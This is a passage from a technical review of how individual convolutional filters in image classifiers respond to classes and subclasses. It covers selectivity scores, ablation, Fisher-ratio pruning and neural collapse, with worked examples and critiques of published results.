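Depending on the cut-offs, none, one or two of the filters would count as single-class. The last column also shows that a tag is not evidence of class selectivity. Filter A's mean response is nine times as high for dogs as for cars, but 84% of cars produce a response above 0, so A gets both tags. A filter active for every image would get every tag, which is no more informative than getting none.

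Recording only whether a filter is active preserves most of the useful information. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by replacing every positive value in AlexNet's maps with 1. With fifth-layer maps, mean average precision fell from 65.6% to 60.8% for classification and from 47.6% to 45.7% for detection. They called the loss negligible, which slightly understates the drop in classification.

Another score avoids the arbitrary choice of a single response cut-off. It uses the entropy of the class labels of all responses at or above a threshold $\tau$. This entropy is 0 if the responses all come from one class. Plotting it as $\tau$ increases gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the filter's score, with lower values meaning higher selectivity. Sorting filters into categories still requires a cut-off on the area.

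### How many filters a class needs

Agrawal and colleagues searched for grandmother filters by ranking pictures of individual objects according to each filter's response and calculating the filter's average precision for every class. In the invented dataset, filter A would score almost 1 for dogs, and C and D would score 0.50, which is chance. B would score about 0.82, because its ranking starts with spaniels and then mixes huskies with cars.

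Except for a few PASCAL classes such as bicycle and cat, even the best five filters lost precision quickly as recall increased. Comparisons between classes need some care, because a random filter's average precision equals the class's share of the pictures. People are by far the most common object in PASCAL, so a person filter has a higher baseline than a sofa filter.

To count the filters each class needs, the researchers ranked all 256 by the size of their weights in a linear classifier, then trained new classifiers on the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. For the network before any fine-tuning on PASCAL, the table shows how many filters were enough to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision achieved with all 256.

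| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues summarize the second column by saying that most classes need around 30 to 40 filters. In their full results, only eight of the 20 classes fall in that range, while nine need more and three need fewer. The summary fits better for the fine-tuned network, where 11 classes fall in the range. A class such as "dog" looks quite different at the two cut-offs. Two filters reach 50%, which suggests that a few filters specialize in dogs, but reaching 90% takes 28 more.

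These counts are upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller set of filters that does equally well. The researchers call their selection greedy, but they ranked the filters only once, using a single classifier. If two filters detect the same thing, both may rank high even though the second adds little.

They also listed the 50 most useful filters for each class and compared the lists. Two random lists would share 19.5% of their filters on average. The real lists generally shared few, although those for related classes shared more, and the researchers took this as further evidence of a distributed code. But low overlap here doesn't mean that each filter serves one class, because 20 lists of 50 make 1,000 entries for only 256 filters. The average filter therefore has to appear on about four lists, and the average overlap can't be lower than about 15%.

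### Filters that raise a class's score

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues defined a filter's importance by what happens to the output without it. They used a version of AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection. For each image of a class, they recorded the network's score for that class, $s_i$, then set filter $j$'s whole feature map to zero and recorded the new score, $s_i^{\,j}$. The filter's discriminativeness for the class is the average drop over the class's images $I$:

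$$\delta_j=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\left(s_i-s_i^{\,j}\right).$$

A filter counted as discriminative for a class if its $\delta_j$ was more than twice the standard deviation of the 256 values for that class. Seven fifth-layer filters met this threshold for cars, and the average was nine per class. Of the 256 filters, 105 were discriminative for at least one of the 16 classes, and the other 151 were discriminative for none.

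The cut-off moves with the data, so it will usually select a few filters whatever the network is like. If the 256 values were nothing but bell-shaped noise around zero, about six filters would still pass. But the effects were larger than noise would produce. Removing all of a class's discriminative filters together lowered its score by 48.6 from an average of 69.2, while removing all the others, about 247 filters, lowered it by only 28.8. (The two drops add up to more than 69.2, so the effects of the two groups are not independent.)

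The figure of 105 is weaker evidence. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues concluded from it that classes share few of these filters and that the network relies on a few specialized filters for each class. Nine filters for each of 16 classes make 144 assignments, so the average discriminative filter serves about 1.4 classes. But picking nine filters at random for each class would be expected to give about 112 distinct filters, so sharing was about as common as chance would predict, or slightly more so. A few filters do matter a great deal for each class, but the total doesn't show that they specialize in it.

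### The most active filters for each class

Badola, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Deep*, find "class-specific" filters in the last convolutional layer, just before the layer that computes the class scores. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the training images of one class through the network and reduce each filter's map to its average.
2. For each image, list the $k_1$ filters with the highest values.
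3. Combine the lists for the whole class and count how often each filter appears.
4. Keep the $k_2$ filters that appear most often.

The final layer computes each class's score separately, as a weighted sum of the filters' responses, so each class can have its own small set of filters, with its other connections deleted. ResNet20, a 20-layer network, has 64 filters at this stage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy fell from 91.17% to 88.59% with five filters per class, and retraining for one epoch raised it to 91.51%. With three filters per class and no retraining, accuracy was 84.16%.

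ImageNet was harder, with accuracy falling from 74.5% to 64.8% when each class kept 50 of the 2,048 filters ResNet50 has at this stage. About ten epochs of retraining raised accuracy to 73.9%, but part of that recovery comes from new weights, so the accuracy before retraining is better evidence about the filters in the original network.

The ranking doesn't account for whether other classes activate the same filters, so a filter that responds strongly to everything would appear on every class's list. With 1,000 classes and 50 filters per class, the lists have 50,000 entries drawn from 2,048 filters, so the average filter appears on about 24 lists. "Class-specific" therefore describes the set of filters for a class, and other classes may share individual filters in that set.

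Badola and colleagues also replaced filter responses with random noise. ResNet20's accuracy fell to 48.97% when they did this to the selected filters and to 82.24% when they did it to others. For ResNet50, the figures were 12.52% and 74.40%. The second ResNet50 figure is puzzling because deleting the unselected connections had lowered accuracy by almost ten points, while noise in unselected filters lowered it by only 0.15. They may have applied noise to only some of those filters, or the noise may have been weak. The paper doesn't give the number of filters or the strength of the noise, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 12.52% and 74.40% is due to which filters received noise.

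### The output of a single filter

In *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023) sort filters by the class scores they produce. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where it classified about 94% of the test images correctly. Then they froze the network up to a chosen layer, connected that layer to ten outputs (one per class), and trained only the new connections.

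To examine one filter, they silenced all the new connections except those coming from it. They ran the 10,000 test images through the network and summed each of the ten outputs over the images in each true class. This gave a 10×10 table with a row for each true class and a column for each output. They divided the table by its largest entry, then changed every entry above 0.3 to 1 and the rest to 0. A cluster is a set of classes whose rows and columns contain only 1s where they cross. Any 1 outside a cluster counts as noise.

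Suppose a filter's average responses to planes, ships and trucks are in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.5, and its weights to the three outputs are in the ratio 1 : 0.9 : 0.7. If it responds little to the other classes and its weights to their outputs are negative, the important part of the table is:

| True class | Plane output | Ship output | Truck output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
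| Ship | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Truck | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

All nine entries are above 0.3, so the three classes form a cluster. With a threshold of 0.6, the cluster would shrink to planes and ships, and the 0.70 in the first row would become noise. Tzach and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 and report that their averages changed only slightly. At every threshold, filters in the last convolutional layer had one cluster each and the least noise.

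These are the averages over four trained copies of VGG-16, with a threshold of 0.3:

| Layer | Accuracy from this layer | Clusters per filter | Classes per cluster | Noise entries per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.5% | 1.36 | 2.24 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 85.2% | 1.46 | 2.10 | 18.3 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 1.30 | 1.66 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 94% | 3.20 | 1.62 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 94% | 1.00 | 2.88 | 1.5 |

In layer 13, the last convolutional layer, 67% of the clusters contain three classes, 19% contain two and 12% contain four. Only 0.4% contain a single class. This method therefore assigns nearly every filter in the layer to several classes. The classes in a cluster needn't have much in common. One published example groups labels 1, 5 and 8, which are cars, dogs and ships in CIFAR-10's usual numbering.

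A network can still identify one class by combining such filters. With 512 filters, ten classes and about three classes per cluster, each class belongs to roughly 150 clusters. A picture of a dog therefore produces about 150 units of support for "dog". Each of those clusters also contains about two other classes, so each of the nine wrong answers gets around 150 × 2/9 = 33 units. Small negative outputs reduce the wrong answers' totals, and Tzach and colleagues estimate that the correct answer is more than five times as strong. Ten classes form only 120 groups of three, which may explain why accuracy stayed at about 94% when they removed some 150 of the 512 filters at random.

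Some of the layer 13 results follow from the arithmetic. After pooling, each filter there gives one number per image, $a$, and its output for class $j$ is $a\,w_j$, where $w_j$ is a fixed weight. The entry for true class $i$ and output $j$ is therefore proportional to $\bar a_i w_j$, where $\bar a_i$ is the filter's average response to class $i$. This has two consequences:

- The output with the largest weight always wins when the filter is active. Tzach and colleagues found that each layer 13 filter, used alone, chose the same label whatever the picture showed, but no other result was possible (unless all ten weights were negative or zero, which would still give one fixed winner).
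- If two classes both pass the threshold on the table's diagonal, at least one of the two entries linking them must pass as well, since $M_{ij}M_{ji}=M_{ii}M_{jj}$. This makes separate clusters hard to form. A layer 10 filter gives four numbers per image, each with its own weights, so it isn't restricted in this way. The drop from 3.2 clusters to one may partly reflect the size of the maps.

Like the class selectivity index, the table uses only class averages, so it can't show whether a filter responds to cats in general or to a few unusual ones. Tzach and colleagues acknowledge that outputs for a particular image can be far from the average, and give this as a reason accuracy stays below 100%.

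### Responding to a class and supporting it

A filter responds to a class if images of that class activate it, and it supports a class if its activity raises the network's score for that class. In the last layer of VGG-16, the response is $\bar a_i$ and the support is $\bar a_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the filter's weight to the class output. A filter can therefore respond strongly to dogs but lower the dog score if its weight to that output is negative. A filter can also support a class without detecting the object itself. For example, a grass filter might raise the score for "cow" because cows often stand in fields.

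Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues collected human judgements of what filters in AlexNet's fifth layer respond to. For an average class, people recognized an object part in the strongest activations of only 7% of all the filters, but of 40% of the discriminative ones, which support the class. Another 18% of the discriminative filters didn't respond to anything that people could identify consistently. One filter in the layer responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, so even a clear response within one class can be a poor guide to what a filter responds to in others.

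*Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017) measures a filter's support for each class by removing the filter and recording how much accuracy the class loses. For three important fifth-layer filters in AlexNet, the classes that lost the most accuracy matched the visual patterns in the patches that activated the filters most. Three selected filters are too few to show how often this match occurs.

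Accuracy can also miss a filter's support for a class when another filter duplicates it. If two filters each add 10 points to the dog score, and "dog" wins by 15, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Both would appear unimportant by accuracy, but the score drop $\delta_j$ would detect both. Similar redundancy may explain why the standard ResNet20 used for comparison in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* still recognized planes after losing the filters most closely related to them.

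### Inspecting channels with ChannelExplorer

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) is an interactive tool that leaves more of the sorting to the user. It reduces each channel's map to one number per image and shows these numbers in a heatmap, with a row for each channel and a column for each image. Images are grouped by class, so a channel that responds to one class has a dark stripe only across that class. In the last convolutional block of InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, the top two rows had such stripes for tiger sharks.

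Another view lists the most active channels for each image and compares the lists in pairs. It divides the number of channels on both lists by the number on at least one, a ratio called the Jaccard similarity. If each list has ten channels and they share five, the similarity is 5/15 = 0.33. High values between images of two classes suggest that the layer does not separate the classes well, as with tiger sharks and great white sharks.

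By default, the heatmap ranks channels by the sum of distances between classes:

$$\zeta=\sum_{u<v} d(\mathbf{c}_u,\mathbf{c}_v),$$

where $\mathbf{c}_u$ lists the channel's responses to the images of class $u$, and $d$ is the Euclidean distance. This ranking doesn't measure class separation alone, because differences between individual images also increase the distance. For the four invented filters, the expected squared difference between a random dog and a random car is 66 for A and 34 for each of B, C and D. The ranking would put A first, but it couldn't distinguish B, which has some class selectivity, from C and D, which have none. The stripes themselves are more informative than a channel's position in the list.

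Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues removed channels from the bottom of the ranking and found that they could remove 74% without lowering mean average precision on ImageNet. In a separate test, nine graduate students picked out channels that seemed unhelpful, and removing those didn't affect performance either. However, all of the students' choices came from the bottom half of the heatmap, so this result may be due more to the ranking than to their judgement. The researchers also warn that a channel that contributes little for the displayed classes may be useful for others, and that the views become crowded beyond about 100 images per class.

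The heatmap shows each image separately, while a table of class averages does not. Filter B would appear as a broken stripe, dark for spaniels and pale for huskies. In InceptionV3, the tool's scatterplot of whole-layer responses showed a similar split within ImageNet's "ox" class, with muskoxen in one group and bulls in the other.

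## Filters that tell members of one class apart

Muskoxen and bulls formed separate groups in ChannelExplorer's scatterplot, although they share one ImageNet label, "ox". Scores built on class averages can't detect splits like this. Measuring how much a filter's response varies within a class isn't enough either, because filters C and D from the first section have the same high within-class variance, but only C separates spaniels from huskies.

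To show that a filter discriminates within a class, researchers need either subclass labels or evidence of a structure that reappears in new photographs. Running the same photographs through the network again doesn't help, because a trained network normally gives a photograph the same response every time. The "noise" in the invented examples comes from everything the subclass labels leave out, such as pose, lighting and background.

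One sign of structure is a response distribution with two humps. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer suggest measuring this as a way to find subgroups without labels. Among dogs, filter C has humps at 1 and 9, while D has a single wide hump if its responses follow a bell curve. This test has two weaknesses:

- It doesn't identify the subgroups. If D responds to grass, it has two humps as well.
- It misses moderate separation. Two equally large, bell-shaped groups merge into one hump when their means are less than two standard deviations apart, although a cut-off between them could still sort up to 84% of the images correctly.

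Another approach is to group the photographs without using the filter, for example by other filters' responses to them, and then check on new photographs whether the filter's mean response differs between the groups. The filter's own responses can't be used for grouping because splitting them separates the means even when there are no subclasses. For example, splitting D's bell-shaped responses to dogs at the median gives two halves whose means differ by 6.6, close to the gap of 8 between C's spaniels and huskies.

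### The subclass selectivity score

Where subclass labels exist, the score of Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer compares each subclass with the rest of its superclass, the broader class that contains it. For filter $n$ and subclass $i$, the basic quantity is

$$s_{n,i}=\frac{\mu_{n,i}-\mu_{n,\text{rest}}}{\sigma_{n,i}+\sigma_{n,\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's pre-activations, and "rest" means all other images in the superclass. For spaniels against huskies, the fraction is (9 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 4 for filters B and C, and 0 for A and D.

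If a cut-off lies the same number of standard deviations from both means, the fraction $s$ equals that number. With bell-shaped responses, the cut-off misplaces 16% of each group when $s$ is 1 and about 2% when $s$ is 2.

To score a whole network, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer take the $k$ filters with the highest fractions for each subclass, average those fractions, and then take the median over all subclasses:

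$$c_1=\operatorname{median}_i\;\operatorname{mean}^{k}_n\; s_{n,i}.$$

If the network consisted only of A, B, C and D, and $k$ were 1, the best fractions would be 4 for spaniels, 0 for huskies, 4 for sedans and 0 for trucks, and the median would be 2. Huskies get 0 because the fraction is signed. B and C respond less to huskies than to spaniels, so both score −4 for huskies, even though their low response identifies a husky as reliably as their high response identifies a spaniel.

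The score is also higher for filters that respond to a single subclass. Suppose a superclass has five subclasses, and a filter averages 9 for two of them and 1 for the other three, with a noise variance of 1. This filter separates the two subclasses from the other three almost perfectly. But when either of the two is scored, "rest" includes the other one, which raises the mean of "rest" to 3 and its standard deviation to 3.6. The fraction is then 1.3, compared with 4 for a filter that responds to one subclass alone.

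### Networks that never saw the subclass labels

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The flower superclass, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trained networks only on the 20 superclass labels, then used the 100 class labels to test whether the filters had separated the classes within each superclass anyway.

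They wanted to know whether such separation correlates with generalization, meaning accuracy on images not used in training. They trained 192 ResNets with different combinations of learning rate, batch size, optimizer, weight decay, dropout, data augmentation, depth and width. Most of the networks classified nearly all of their training images correctly, so the differences in test accuracy weren't due to failure to learn the training set.

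They compared the ranking by $c_1$ with the ranking by test performance using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. They calculated it separately for changes in each setting and averaged the eight results. The average was 0.71 with $k=30$ and 0.69 with $k=1$, the latter corresponding to agreement on about 85% of pairs. At $k=1$ the score uses only one filter per subclass, which is at most 100 of a network's 1,920 to 2,880 filters. Since so few filters predict generalization nearly as well as the larger set, the separation of subclasses seems to depend heavily on individual filters.

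Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer tested three other measures. The silhouette score uses subclass labels to measure whether images of the same subclass lie close together in a whole layer's responses. The other two measures need no subclass labels. One is the ratio of standard deviations from the first section, calculated for single filters, and the other is the same ratio calculated for layers from the distances between pairs of images. The table shows the average correlations alongside the best result for sharpness, an established predictor of generalization that depends on how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights.

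| Measure | ResNets, 20 superclasses | ResNets, 100 classes | VGG networks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass selectivity of filters | 0.71 | – | – |
| Silhouette score of layers | 0.70 | – | – |
| Spread within a class, filters | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Spread within a class, layers | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The label-free measure for filters does well even though it can't distinguish C from D, perhaps because it averages only the filters with the largest relative spread in a class. Many of these may well respond to one subclass and little else, like B. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer show one filter whose standard deviation for a class is 2.47 times its standard deviation for the dataset. In a balanced dataset of 20 classes, that class would account for about 30% of the filter's total variance, while the average share per class is at most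 5%. So the measure can be useful for comparing networks even though a high value doesn't prove that a particular filter discriminates.

These correlations don't establish that separating subclasses improves generalization. For data augmentation, which here meant training on shifted and flipped copies of the images, the correlation with $c_1$ was 1.0, so networks trained with augmentation had both higher subclass selectivity and better test performance. But augmentation might improve the two independently. Changing one setting at a time can't rule this out, though it does prevent the other seven settings from distorting the comparison. The relationship was also much weaker for some settings, with correlations of 0.38 for weight decay and 0.31 for batch size. Stronger evidence would come from changing subclass separation directly and measuring the effect on accuracy.

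### The rocket filter

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer took a ResNet with 82.31% test accuracy on the superclasses and found the most selective filter for each of the 100 subclasses. The filter for rockets was the most selective of these, and very few subclasses had one that came close. During training, its responses to rockets gradually separated from its responses to the rest of the superclass, as if the network had been learning to recognize rockets. The filter for rays, the subclass with the median score, showed the same change to a lesser extent.

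The rocket filter is therefore an extreme case, and choosing the best of roughly 2,000 filters for every subclass guarantees some high scores. Still, a separation this clear is unlikely to be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images of rockets. A more serious doubt is whether the filter detects rockets themselves. CIFAR-100 puts them in the same superclass as lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors, so a filter for open sky or tall, thin shapes might also separate them well.

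All members of a superclass share a label, so it isn't obvious why training should produce filters that tell them apart. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, investigated this in small, fully connected networks trained on artificial data with known clusters. Within one class, training raised a unit's average pre-activation for the clusters that already activated it most and lowered it for those that activated it least, a mechanism he calls "winner-take-most". For example, if a unit initially responded slightly more to spaniels than to huskies, training would widen the gap, although both have the label "dog". Some units ended up separating clusters of the same class more strongly than clusters of different classes. It is uncertain whether the same process produced the rocket filter, because artificial clusters are much simpler than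 photographs and the networks had no convolutional filters.

### Within-class variance as waste

Research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting parts of them, often treats within-class variance as a defect. The idea goes back to Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936 that looks for measurements with a large between-class variance $\sigma_b^2$ and a small within-class variance $\sigma_w^2$. For a single filter, the Fisher ratio is

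$$v=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_w^2}.$$

The ratio is 16 for filter A, 0.44 for B, and 0 for C and D. A pruning method that used this ratio would delete C and D first, then B.

In *Deep LDA-Pruned Nets for Efficient Facial Gender Classification*, Tian, Arbel and Clark (2017) trained VGG-16 to classify faces as male or female, then scored the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. Each filter's score was the share of its variance due to the class label, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, which ranks filters in the same order as the Fisher ratio. One filter responded to goatees and another to glasses. Both had high variance, but the goatee filter scored higher because goatees are common among men and rare among women, whereas both men and women wear glasses.

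On the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, four filters and a new classifier were enough to match the original network's accuracy of 90.3%. The smaller network took up about one seventieth of the space and ran 11 times as fast. Accuracy reached 92.4% with 63 filters, but this was the best result across many filter counts, so it slightly overstates the method's accuracy. On a larger collection of celebrity portraits, the best pruned version reached 97.7%, slightly below the original 98.0%.

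A later version of the method, *Task-specific Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (Tian, Arbel and Clark, 2019), calculates the ratio only in the final hidden layer and traces backwards to find which earlier filters contribute to the units it keeps. It then deletes the other filters and retrains the network. The table compares the test accuracy of its smallest networks with that of networks pruned to the same size by the sum of each filter's weights.

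| Task and network | Parameters kept | Original | Fisher ratio | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Inception | 2.6 of 6.0 million | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| Age from faces, Inception | 1.1 of 6.0 million | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| Gender from faces, VGG16 | 3.1 of 138 million | 91% | 92% | 85% |
| Smile or no smile, VGG16 | 1.8 of 138 million | 91% | 90% | 83% |

Most of the dramatic reduction in VGG16 came from its fully connected layers, which held most of the network's parameters and lost almost all of them. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the rival method, because Tian and colleagues gave it their own pruning rate for each layer instead of rates chosen to suit it. And since the networks were retrained, the remaining filters may have taken over work that the deleted ones did.

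These results are consistent with the evidence that separating subclasses is useful, because a subclass filter in an earlier layer can help to build a class filter in a later one. Suppose filter E is the counterpart of B, with a mean of 9 for huskies, 1 for everything else, and a noise variance of 1. Its Fisher ratio is also 0.44. A later filter that adds B and E has a mean of 10 for both breeds of dog and 2 for both kinds of car. If the noise in B and E is independent, the sum has a between-class variance of 16 and a within-class variance of 2, so its ratio is 8. Deleting B and E for their low scores would remove the inputs that the later filter uses to separate dogs from cars.

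Tian and colleagues justify scoring units one at a time by observing that active units in the final hidden layer were nearly uncorrelated. B and E don't meet that condition, because one responds to dogs exactly when the other doesn't. The 2019 method traces back from the final layer, so it could keep both if a useful later unit depended on them. At high pruning rates, it was up to 6 percentage points more accurate than an earlier method that applied discriminant analysis directly to convolutional features.

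### Scoring filters as a group

Hu, Che and colleagues (2021), in *CATRO*, object to judging filters separately. Two filters that each look important may detect the same thing, they argue, and two that look unimportant may work well together. Their method scores a set of filters $\mathcal I$ by a trace ratio. With one number per image, it amounts to

$$\lambda(\mathcal I)=\frac{\sum_{n\in\mathcal I}\sigma_{b,n}^2}{\sum_{n\in\mathcal I}\sigma_{w,n}^2}.$$

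The procedure starts with a random set of filters, calculates $\lambda$, and ranks every filter by its between-class variance minus $\lambda$ times its within-class variance. It keeps the highest-ranked filters, recalculates $\lambda$, and repeats until the ratio stops rising, which usually takes three or four rounds.

The filters in a set affect one another's ranking through $\lambda$, but the ratio has no term for the correlation between them, so it solves neither of the problems that motivated it. B and E together score (4 + 4)/(9 + 9) = 0.44, the same as each does alone, although their sum is an excellent dog detector. Filter A and an exact copy of it score 32/2 = 16, while A and B score 20/10 = 2, so the method would rank the redundant pair higher.

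The method still worked well in practice. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues removed 54% of the arithmetic in a 56-layer ResNet, and after fine-tuning its accuracy was 93.87%, 0.03 points below the original. For a 32-layer ResNet, removing 56.1% lowered accuracy by 0.77 points. SCOP, a competing method, removed 55.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.53 points, though from a lower starting accuracy. So pruning by trace ratio is competitive, but these results don't show that it is competitive because it models the joint effect of filters.

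The task also determines which variance is wasted. Hu and colleagues describe a traffic-sign network that has to run on a vehicle in a small town with only a few types of sign, where filters for other signs are of little use. Conversely, finer labels can make variance useful. Filter C has a Fisher ratio of 0 when the classes are "dog" and "car", but the same responses give it a ratio of 16 when the classes are spaniels, huskies, sedans and trucks.

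### Latent subclasses

Most datasets don't come with subclass labels. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) presents *Blocks*, an interactive tool that helps people look for latent subclasses, which are unlabeled groups within a class. The user picks a class and a layer, and the tool computes the correlation between the layer's responses to each pair of images. It then reorders the images so that similar ones are next to each other. Subclasses appear as blocks in the resulting grid, beside thumbnails of the images and a map of the filters each image activates. For ImageNet's "mushroom" class, the blocks corresponded to different types of mushroom, such as red ones. Selecting a block sorts the filters by their response to it, which makes it easier to find filters that separate one type from the others.

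The reordering always puts similar images together, so some apparent blocks may be accidental. Readers can check a block by looking at its thumbnails. If they all show red mushrooms, for example, the images share an obvious trait that the tool didn't use to group them. But people easily find something in common among a few pictures, so a stricter test would look for the same groups in new images.

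Filters that separate members of a class can also help explain errors. Alsallakh and colleagues examined the four filters most relevant to strawberries in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. One responded to red objects, two to dots or bumps, and one to natural objects with a triangular shape. Unripe strawberries and black-and-white photographs of strawberries didn't activate the red filter, and the network often misclassified them. The red filter helps separate strawberries from other classes, but it also separates ripe strawberries from unripe ones, which is a disadvantage in this case.

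Subclasses that activate different filters in the middle of a network can still lead to the same answer, because the final layers combine many filters. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) studies units that respond to several appearances of one class. The output unit for "grocery store", for example, has to respond to both storefronts and rows of produce. Earlier versions of activation maximization tended to mix them into one confusing picture. The newer method generates a separate picture for each type of image that activates the unit, and the paper shows eight types for "grocery store".

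A multifaceted unit of this kind isn't necessarily good at within-class discrimination. If it responds equally to storefronts and produce, its response doesn't indicate which one is in the picture. The sum of B and E is also multifaceted because it responds to spaniels and huskies alike, whereas B and E each respond to only one breed. Assessing within-class discrimination therefore requires both listing the different appearances a unit responds to and comparing how strongly it responds to each.

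### Neural collapse

Training often continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss, the quantity that training reduces, can still fall as the network becomes more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, including ImageNet. They trained 480 networks in total and recorded the responses of the last layer before the class scores. Four things happened together:

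1. The responses to all training images of a class moved toward the class mean, so within-class variance shrank toward zero.
2. The class means moved as far apart as possible, at equal distances from their common center and at equal angles to one another.
3. The weights for each class score lined up with that class's mean.
4. The network's decision came down to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

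They called this neural collapse. The angle in the second step depends only on the number of classes, $C$, since its cosine approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Two classes end up in opposite directions, three at 120° to each other, and ten at about 96°.

Papyan and colleagues used the same variance split as for a single filter, but applied it to all the filters in the layer at once. If $\Sigma_T$, $\Sigma_B$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the total, between-class and within-class covariance matrices, then $\Sigma_T=\Sigma_B+\Sigma_W$, and collapse means that $\Sigma_W$ approaches zero. A standard measure of its progress is

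$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and $\dagger$ denotes a generalized inverse. For a single filter with some class selectivity, this is just the Fisher ratio turned upside down and divided by the number of classes. It is 0.03 for A and 1.1 for B.

If collapse were complete, every filter in that layer would give the same response to all training images of a class, so it could at most tell classes apart. But collapse is gradual, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its characteristics appear even before the network has fitted all its training images. The effect also concerns the last layer, so it doesn't imply that filters in earlier layers stop separating subclasses.

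Papyan and colleagues found that networks became more accurate on new images and more robust during this phase. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in several settings, networks with stronger collapse on the training images performed worse on test images and new tasks. The result for new tasks is plausible, since a network that no longer distinguishes between dogs will be less useful for recognizing breeds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes neural collapse as often beneficial, and links it to the size of the network, the loss and the way training proceeds.

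### What remains after collapse

A filter can clearly separate subclasses even when its within-class variance is small. Suppose filter B's mean is now 5.04 for spaniels, 4.96 for huskies and 1 for all cars, and the standard deviation of its noise falls to 0.01. The class label now accounts for 99.98% of the variance, so the filter looks almost completely collapsed. But the subclass selectivity fraction is (5.04 − 4.96)/(0.01 + 0.01) = 4, the same as before.

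Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer saw a similar contrast in their ResNets. Both measures of spread within a class dropped sharply in the second-to-last layer, while subclass selectivity and the silhouette score did not. The spread measures dropped because they are relative to the whole dataset, whose classes are far apart by that layer. The other two measures compare images only with members of the same superclass.

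Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether a network separates subclasses that share a label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained an 18-layer ResNet on the five merged labels. The last-layer representations collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but the two original classes still formed separate groups inside each cluster, even after 1,000 epochs.

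To measure how much information remained, they tried to recover the ten original classes without using the original labels:

1. They reduced the last layer's responses to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar images close together.
2. Within each merged class, they used a clustering algorithm to divide the images into two groups.
3. They treated the resulting ten groups as labels and trained a linear classifier on the layer's responses to predict them.

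The classifier reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as an 18-layer ResNet trained with all ten labels. This is good evidence that the structure is real and carries over to new images, because the labels used for testing played no part in forming the groups. However, the clustering algorithm was given the correct number of groups in each merged class (two), which wouldn't normally be known for a class such as "mushroom".

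Yang and colleagues also did the opposite, randomly splitting each original class in two to give 20 labels. In both experiments the responses first formed ten clusters, matching the real classes, and only later collapsed into five or 20. The visual similarity of the images therefore shaped the responses early in training, and the labels, even when arbitrary, had more influence later.

Airplanes and dogs look much less alike than spaniels and huskies, so these experiments are a fairly easy test of whether subclasses survive. The result also applies to a whole layer, whose individual filters may separate the subclasses only weakly. For example, the last layer of an 18-layer ResNet has 512 filters. If each had a subclass selectivity of 0.2, a cut-off on any one filter's response would misplace 42% of the images. If the filters' noise were independent, adding up all 512 responses would raise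 the selectivity to about 4.5, enough to separate the subclasses almost perfectly.

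## What happens when filters of each category are removed

A filter's selectivity score doesn't show how much the network uses it; a filter may respond strongly to dogs and contribute little to the network's output. Ablation tests a filter's contribution by disabling it and measuring how the network's performance changes. In 2018, two groups ablated class-selective filters and drew nearly opposite conclusions, mostly because one measured performance over all classes together and the other measured it for each class separately.

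### The steps of an ablation

1. Run labelled images through the intact network and record its accuracy, both overall and for each class.
2. Pick a filter and replace every value in its feature map with a fixed number, usually zero. The other filters keep their weights, and nobody retrains the network.
3. Run the same images again and subtract the new accuracy from the old.
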